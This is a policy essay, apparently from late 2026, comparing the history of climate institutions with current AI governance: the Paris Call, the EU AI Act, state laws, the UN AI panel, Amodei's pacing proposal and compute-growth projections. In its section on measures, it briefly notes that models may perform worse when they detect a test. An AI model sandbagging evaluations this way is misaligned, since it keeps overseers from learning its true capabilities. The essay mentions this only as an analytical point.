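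The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, and its list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

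Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions. The United States and China matter more than all the other countries together. According to the UN panel, their institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. Three of the leading American companies signed for themselves, but neither of the two governments that could hold most of the industry to a promise signed.

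The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, systems for sharing alerts about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. The declaration sets no deadlines for these commitments and no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, told reporters that the declaration lacks teeth.

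The wording on outside testing is especially weak. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models can keep that promise without changing anything, which is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom meant by shallow cooperation. The promise about shutdown mechanisms could require more, at least from any company that doesn't yet have them for models it uses internally.

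Two weeks later, Guterres made a firmer request. At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's closing document mainly called for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

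As secretary-general, Guterres cannot oblige any government to meet his call. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments during nearly all of the year he gave them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures have signed since September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and that earlier deadline is about to pass.

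### What the laws can stop

Nobody can be stopped from doing anything under the pledges. The laws are stronger, but they differ a good deal in whom they reach.

| Measure | Who must obey | What officials can do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the European market | Fine the company, restrict sales or have the model withdrawn | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
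| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models | Seek penalties for failing to publish, report or follow a safety plan | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same, with higher penalties for repeat offences | From January 2027 |
| China's measures on generative AI | Companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public | Keep a service from the public until it passes a security assessment | Since August 2023 |
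| British and American testing institutes | Nobody | Test models that companies agree to share | Since 2023–24 |

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell in Europe. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

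Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

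The Act doesn't require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission's strongest powers apply to models on the market, and it has much less power over a model that a company trains and uses only internally, outside the EU.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

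Each company writes its own plan and breaks the law if it ignores it. A developer with a cautious plan could be liable for conduct that would be legal for a developer with a lax one. California cannot block a release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor insisted on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Both laws may also face federal court challenges, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws.

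China has the clearest power to stop a release, because a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the general public. Officials use this process largely to control chatbots' output, including on politics. These requirements do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

The testing institutes have the least power, although they know the most about dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release under voluntary agreements. A company may refuse testing, limit what the testers can see, or release the model regardless of what they find. The institutes still have some influence, because a company may fix a flaw they discover, and few companies would want to explain why they ignored a government laboratory's warning.

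### Proposals that are not yet law

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Along with a warning, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Like the 1965 request for carbon dioxide research, this was a request for preparation, so a government could grant it in full without slowing any company down.

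Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and undergo outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the law would make a company with a much stronger new model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

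The power to block training would be the largest change, since neither the European nor the American laws provide it. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is modest by comparison. According to one study the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, so the wait would cover about a quarter to three quarters of a doubling. That could give evaluators time to find a serious problem, but probably not to solve it.

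David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). He meant that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some force, because a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would be among the first to benefit if fewer competitors reached the frontier. But the waiting period and the power to block training would restrict the leading companies most, including Anthropic. A producer's self-interest also doesn't make a rule bad, as DuPont's support for limits on CFCs showed.

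A legislature could address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers, as California did, and by having the government choose the evaluators. It would be harder to satisfy someone who thinks the risks are too small to justify any such law.

### What could play the part of emissions

Nobody knows whether any of this has made AI safer, largely because there is no agreed measure. Carbon dioxide emissions are a good measure for the climate because researchers can add them up across countries, compare them with what they would otherwise have been, and calculate roughly how much warming each billion tonnes causes. There are several possible measures for AI, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

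*Training compute* is the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Lawmakers in the EU and California used it for their thresholds because it is the easiest measure to count. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or roughly fourfold a year. Companies rarely publish the number, so outsiders have to infer it from chips, electricity and training time, and estimates for the newest models are even rougher.

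A more basic weakness is that compute has no fixed relation to harm. Developers keep getting better performance from the same number of operations, and a model can also perform better when given longer to work on each answer, which adds nothing to its training total. Compute could therefore fall while the danger grew, or rise while the danger shrank if developers used more of it to make models safe. Climate researchers would be in a similar position if they knew the size of every economy but not its emission intensity.

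*Capability* is closer to the source of the danger. The UN panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools such as search, so the scores are not strictly comparable. CyberGym measures a hazard more directly, since it tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

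Tests like these soon stop measuring capability reliably, because models approach full marks, have seen the answers during training, or perform worse when they detect a test. A good score is also not a harm in itself, since people can use the ability to reproduce a security flaw to repair it. Capability might keep rising just as fast even if safety policy succeeded completely, so it cannot measure the policy's success unless the aim is to slow AI down.

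Most of the new laws and pledges should change the share of models that outsiders test before release, but no official series tracks that share. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, is the nearest substitute. It examined 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them, so at most 7 (23%) had disclosed any. The true share could be higher because some companies may have had tests done without announcing them. The survey also covered agents rather than the models underneath, and was not limited to tests done before release.

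Even an accurate figure would be easy to inflate. Someone would have to decide whether a week of typing questions into a finished product counts the same as a month with access to the model's inner workings. A company could submit every model to testers, ignore what they found and still score 100%. The figure would also leave out models that a company uses only internally.

Outside testing is the most useful of these measures for judging whether governments and companies are keeping their promises, and the easiest to start collecting. It would still measure the response rather than the harm, like counting climate laws instead of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Reports of serious incidents come closer to measuring harm, and the OECD and MIT keep databases of them. But the number of reports rises when reporting improves, and it would give little warning of a catastrophe that happened only once.

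### Two bodies tested against Dimitrov's definition

Dimitrov defines an institution as empty if its mandate excludes making or carrying out policy. The UN's scientific panel fits this definition, but the European AI Office does not, because it is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the same formula the IPCC uses, and it publishes evidence without setting rules or enforcing standards (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel*, 2026). Governments wrote those limits into its mandate. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) criticizes the panel for documenting the concentration of AI in a few firms but recommending no reform that would shift control away from them, though he adds that the UN could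 not impose such a reform. Strictly speaking, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

There is little sign so far that governments are using the panel as a decoy, the role Dimitrov expects of empty institutions. Guterres has cited the panel while arguing for common baselines and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and the leaders of 21 countries asked for mandatory testing less than three months after its report. The American government, which has the most companies to regulate, has rejected the panel rather than use it as an excuse not to regulate. A better test will come in late 2027, when Guterres's year runs out. If governments then answer demands for a framework by saying the panel needs time to finish its work, Dimitrov's argument will fit much better.

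The AI Office is not empty by this definition, because its purpose is to carry out policy. Its staff can question a company and examine its model, and the Commission can then fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. But the definition depends only on the mandate, so an office that never used its powers would not count as empty either. Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 were also binding, but inspectors enforced them poorly. The European enforcement powers are only four months old. Evidence of their effect would be a model that a company changed, delayed or withdrew only because European officials required it to.

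## What the climate record does and does not imply for AI

People concerned with AI draw three conflicting lessons from the climate record.

1. *Institutions come first and action follows*, so governments should build them early.
2. *Institutions can take the place of action*, so people should judge them only by what they bind.
3. *The cases differ too much* for either lesson to carry over.

The same person can find support for the first two. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline of early AI warnings, asked whether the world's main decision-makers would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". His reasons for doubt included their handling of climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. He also set out a case for optimism, without endorsing it. Part of that case was that decision-makers had put large resources into climate change once they could see the problem,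 so they might do the same for AI.

Both points can be true, since governments can spend heavily on a problem and still fail to solve it. Muehlhauser's own answer in *Elites and AI* was "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more work. He saw more than a 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals, and he expected elites' safety measures to be insufficient either way. The climate record supports the second worry more than the first, because Keeling's measurements were a visible signal by 1960 and emissions still kept rising for decades.

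### Whether action follows institutions

The order of events seems to support the first lesson. The IPCC came in 1988, the UNFCCC in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and governments signed an ozone convention with no binding limits two years before the Montreal Protocol. *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem*, a 2014 bibliography by the political scientist Bentley Allan, reviews the main histories of climate politics. It is on the website of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Allan thinks governments would probably not have supported the UNFCCC without the American academy's reports, the Villach conference and the IPCC's first assessment.

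But several of the scholars he reviews think knowledge alone was not enough. Daniel Bodansky also credits a small group of activist scientists, general worry about the environment after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the hot summer of 1988. Paul Edwards lists three conditions for a problem to reach the political agenda: a crisis, a constituency that cares about it, and a theory of why it is happening and how to resolve it. David Hart and David Victor argue that people pushing a policy have to wait for an event that draws attention, and then often use knowledge scientists have had for some time.

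If Hart and Victor are right, an early institution is useful mainly because it has something ready when the event comes. In 1988 scientists had an estimate of the warming and a target for emissions, but nobody had a workable plan for replacing fossil fuel. Agrawala argues, in a paper that Allan summarises, that by 1985 climate science was as advanced as ozone science had been when governments negotiated the ozone convention. The obstacles were that a climate treaty would require countries to rebuild their energy supplies and would need developing countries to join, which nobody had yet prepared them to do. More scientific certainty could not remove either obstacle. Roger Pielke similarly complains that the American government's climate research programme concentrated on prediction and gave Congress few policy options.

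The first lesson also depends on which institutions people remember. The UN Forum on Forests has existed since 2000, but no forest treaty has followed. Someone who studies only the bodies that preceded a treaty will overestimate how often such bodies lead to one.

Some binding rules on AI came before the global assessment. China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year before the UN created its scientific panel. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) nevertheless calls global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI. The ozone case contradicts this, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone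 hole.

Jared Perlo, a policy analyst, gives a similar example from the climate talks in *After Paris* (2025). He points out that governments meeting in Berlin in 1995 judged their earlier efforts inadequate and prepared the way for binding cuts, although a strong scientific consensus was still years off. He wanted the AI summits to do the same and draft an agreement before the risks become concrete, so that governments have one to use when they do. This fits Hart and Victor's account well. His other advice comes from Kyoto, where he thinks optimistic negotiators failed to consider whether the US Senate would accept a treaty that exempted China. The Senate had already told them it would not, in a 95–0 vote five months before the protocol.

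Just after the Paris summit of February 2025, Perlo called for serious talks on binding agreements to begin at the next summit. In November 2026, Guterres was still asking governments to start work on a framework.

### The debate over an "IPCC for AI"

In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues proposed in *Nature* an intergovernmental panel on information technology in general, not just AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023) quotes their main argument, that nations cannot hope to negotiate without a clearer picture of what is happening and what they could do about it. The panel would represent UN member states. It could identify where companies disclose too little and encourage regulators to demand more.

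*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, called for an "independent, expert-led body" to inform governments. Despite the title, its design differed from the IPCC's. An article in the magazine Noema proposed a global AI observatory that would work closely with governments, as the IPCC does, but much faster. The main disagreement since then has been over whether governments should be members.

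In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008, explains what membership achieves. She wrote it for people designing a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure. Her central lesson is that the people who must act on a report should help make it and be accountable to it. IPCC governments decide that a report is needed, approve its outline, comment on the draft and approve the summary line by line. To comment on a draft, officials have to learn the subject, and their ministries have to agree on a position. By the time the report comes out, the officials regard it partly as their own.

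Hadrien Pouget, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The US Department of Energy's dismissal of the Villach report is a good example from the climate record.

Including governments as members is slow, however, and gives them a chance to interfere. Hughes reports that governments negotiating the summaries have had text reworded and whole sections removed, and that the process has become more political as they have taken more interest. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends two separate reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, and independent scientists would publish a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced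 AI. The paper warns that a UN report written by scientists alone might say less about those risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement.

The UN chose an independent panel anyway. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its members, and that rich countries strongly opposed this. In the 1980s it was the American government that insisted on government membership in the IPCC. The AI panel has no assembly of member states to set its rules, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. Oweke thinks that complete isolation from governments could make the panel's findings irrelevant to policy.

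A panel independent of governments is still open to other kinds of influence. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's forty experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* adds that three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for the panel's work, which is awkward for a body that warns about concentrated power.

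The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, suggested a compromise before the UN decided. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have put a council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. A fuller version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), favoured two-thirds votes over the IPCC's consensus. If all 40 states voted, 27 could overrule the other 13, so a handful of governments could not have caused a deadlock like the one over the IPCC's timetable. An outvoted government could still disown the report, which would matter a great deal if that government were American or Chinese.

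US behaviour suggests that both sides overrate membership. American officials could block wording in IPCC summaries, but the United States left the IPCC anyway. They had no such power over the AI panel, and they opposed it from the start.

The ozone assessments are even stronger evidence. Scientists write them without line-by-line government approval, yet governments have repeatedly acted on them. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their limits at least every four years in light of the experts' findings, so an assessment always arrives shortly before a decision. Hughes similarly argues that accountability should be built into the negotiating body as well as the panel. The UN's AI panel reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI but have no limits to review, and adding government members to the panel would not fix that.

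### Whether institutions replace action

Some American officials supported the IPCC in the hope of delaying a treaty, but the panel helped to prepare one. In a 1988 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the panel to recommend possible responses, including elements for a future climate convention, as Hughes describes. Two years later, governments moved that work to a separate negotiating committee, which produced the UNFCCC in 1992.

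Judging institutions only by whether they bind anyone would also give some wrong answers. Keeling's measurements bound nobody, but without them governments would have had little to negotiate about. The Copenhagen Accord was not binding, but its 2°C aim became part of the Paris Agreement. Kyoto's targets were binding but lowered world emissions by only a few percent. The German subsidies that helped make solar panels cheap did not come from a climate treaty, and they may have done more than Kyoto.

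The second lesson also makes some laws look stronger than they are. California's law counts as binding because each developer must follow the safety plan it wrote, even if that plan requires very little.

A more useful question is whether anyone has to act differently when the evidence gets worse. Parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits after new scientific assessments. The EU's AI Act has a modest equivalent. It provides for a panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a model they consider dangerous, and an alert can lead to an investigation. But if the UN's panel on AI reported next year that the risk had doubled, no government or company would have to do anything.

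### Differences that matter

The third lesson is that AI and climate change are too different to compare. Some of the differences make action on AI easier, and others make it harder.

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but only a few companies build frontier AI, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Perlo thinks it unlikely that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to AI as they do to emissions. Having so few parties makes agreement easier. In the treaty game, ten countries could sustain a treaty of only two members, which missed most of the possible gain. With only two countries in the world, each gains 0.5 when both cut and nothing when either leaves, so the treaty holds and captures all of the possible gain.

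But either of the two countries can wreck the treaty. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that UN resolutions on AI would be "effectively impotent" if either country pulled back. The number of developers may also not stay small. Anyone can use a model that its developer has released for download, and nobody can recall the copies, which remain after the release stops, just as carbon dioxide stays in the air after emissions stop.

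Governments can also control the supply of chips, which they could never do with coal. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A treaty could therefore restrict chip sales to countries that don't join, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But so far the United States has used chip controls mostly to stay ahead of China, which gives China a strong reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the controls will be much less useful to a future treaty.

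The rewards for being first make it harder to act on warnings about AI. A country that keeps burning coal while others stop saves money but gains no permanent lead, whereas governments and companies often believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain one. In the two-country game, suppose a country that secretly breaks the treaty gets a lead worth 0.8 before the other notices and stops cutting too. Breaking the treaty is then worth more than staying in it, which is worth 0.5. If inspectors detected the breach soon enough to reduce the lead to 0.4, staying would be worth more. Verification therefore matters more for AI than it did for climate, where a country gains little by cheating for a year.

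A race also puts any country that holds back alone, as Britain did with its climate target in 2008, at a disadvantage. But the optimistic case that Muehlhauser set out in 2013 included the argument that selfishness might favour safety more with AI than with climate change. A minister who ignored carbon dioxide in 1965 could expect to die before the worst of the damage. Someone who causes a catastrophe with AI may well experience it and could die in it, but that prospect restrains only people who think the catastrophe is likely.

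A more serious difference is that AI risk has no agreed measure. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,600 risks in seven domains, according to The Global Observatory, and nobody has a way of adding them up. AI forecasts are also much vaguer. The Charney report gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, while expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The same article notes that companies control most of the data an assessment would need, whereas the IPCC could rely mainly on public research.

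This rules out a target like Toronto's for the total risk from AI, but it doesn't rule out all limits. The Montreal Protocol limited the production of listed chemicals, which governments could count in tonnes, rather than the size of the ozone hole. It left scientists to work out how the ozone layer would respond. A treaty on AI could similarly limit or inspect particular activities, such as very large training runs, before anyone agrees on how to measure the danger. The main weakness of this approach is that nobody yet understands how training compute relates to harm, whereas chemists understood how CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

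Despite these differences, one lesson from the ozone case applies fairly well to AI. Cheap substitutes did more to reduce CFC production than the design of the assessment body. The nearest equivalent for AI is a method of testing or controlling models that requires little of a developer's time or money. A government can pay for such research without waiting for a treaty, as the German government paid for solar panels. But a company in a race would still be put at a disadvantage by a safer model that arrived six months late.

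### How far AI could change in one IPCC cycle

Speed is the difference people mention most often. Computing power gives a rough idea of its size. On Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4, the compute used to train a leading model grew about fourfold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. If growth stays constant:

compute after n years = compute today × (yearly growth)ⁿ

An IPCC cycle lasts about seven years, and the IPCC was founded thirty-one years after 1957. The fourfold rate comes from just two models, so the table also gives results for slower and faster growth.

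| Growth per year | After 7 years | After 31 years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | about 2,200 times | about 6 × 10¹⁴ times |
| Fourfold | about 16,000 times | about 5 × 10¹⁸ times |
| Fivefold | about 78,000 times | about 5 × 10²¹ times |

Between 1957 and 1988, annual fossil emissions grew by a factor of 2.75, from 8 to 22 GtCO2. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by the same factor in about nine months.

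The 31-year figures are impossible. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so fourfold annual growth for 31 years would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10⁴⁵ operations. A current AI chip performs roughly a trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, the run would use more than two months of the Sun's entire energy output. Chips will improve, but not by nearly enough, so growth will slow long before then.

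The seven-year figure is physically possible, though companies may not be able to afford the chips it would require. It implies a training run of about 8 × 10³⁰ operations, which at today's efficiency would use around 7% of the electricity the world generates in a year. With chips ten times as efficient, it would use less than 1%.

On these figures, a report on a seven-year cycle would describe models built with far less compute than those in use when it came out. This does not mean that AI would become 16,000 times as capable or as dangerous, because compute has no fixed relation to either.

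*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, according to the panel, the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it increases three- to eightfold in the year between two of the panel's annual reports. Annual reports are a great improvement on the IPCC's schedule, but each will still be out of date before the next one arrives.

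*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* calls time the biggest challenge. It says the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch, whereas some people in the industry expected human-level AI within about three years. That count starts from a first, smaller meeting at Villach in 1980, but the IPCC launched three years after the better-known conference of 1985. The UN's AI panel was set up even faster, so reports no longer seem to be the main source of delay.

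Laws are much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. Fourfold annual growth over that period comes to a factor of about 1,600. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after such models had become important.

The UN panel has warned that governments need good evidence to regulate AI well, but that waiting for it may leave them no time to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The Charney report gave almost the same warning in 1979. But climate scientists could study the same gas for decades, while AI researchers study models that companies replace within months. That weakens the case both for waiting and for writing detailed rules that fit only today's models.

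### What to check in an AI body

The climate record suggests checking whether any new AI body has three things the Montreal Protocol had: the power to stop something, a measure fixed in advance, and a date.

| Agreement or body | Can it stop something? | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production of listed chemicals | Tonnes, weighted by harm to ozone | Year by which each chemical must go |
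| Kyoto Protocol | Binding limits, but a country could leave | Emissions, mostly compared with 1990 | 2008–2012 |
| Paris Agreement | No | A shared temperature aim; each country chooses its own pledge | New pledges every five years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | None | A report every year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sale in Europe | Compute decides who is covered; no set level of acceptable risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
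| Paris Call | No | None | None |

The value of a body's power to stop something depends on exactly what it can stop and when. The power to block sales comes too late if the harm happens while a company is training a model or using it internally. A body that can't stop anything can still be worth having if another body must respond to its findings, as the ozone scientists' work shows.

The Toronto target named a quantity and a baseline, so it is clear that the world missed it. The UNFCCC promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous, so for years nobody could tell whether governments were failing. The companies that promised in Seoul not to build models with "intolerable" risks also left that word undefined. Someone other than the companies should define it in measurable terms before the test results are known.

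The choice of baseline needs care. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions against 1990 levels, which rewarded the former Soviet countries for an economic collapse. A compute threshold has a different weakness, which is that it quickly goes out of date. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest training runs would be 64 times as big after three years, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models would cover many ordinary ones. Lawmakers can raise the threshold, but they should also check whether the older, cheaper models have become safe enough to leave out.

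A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. In the dispute over the IPCC's timetable, the governments that want a later date benefit from every meeting that ends without a decision. A waiting period for new AI models, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, would have the same flaw if a company could go ahead whenever the evaluators ran out of time. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by requiring rich countries to stop producing the main CFCs by 1996 unless the members agreed that a particular use was essential. If they failed to agree, the ban stayed in force.
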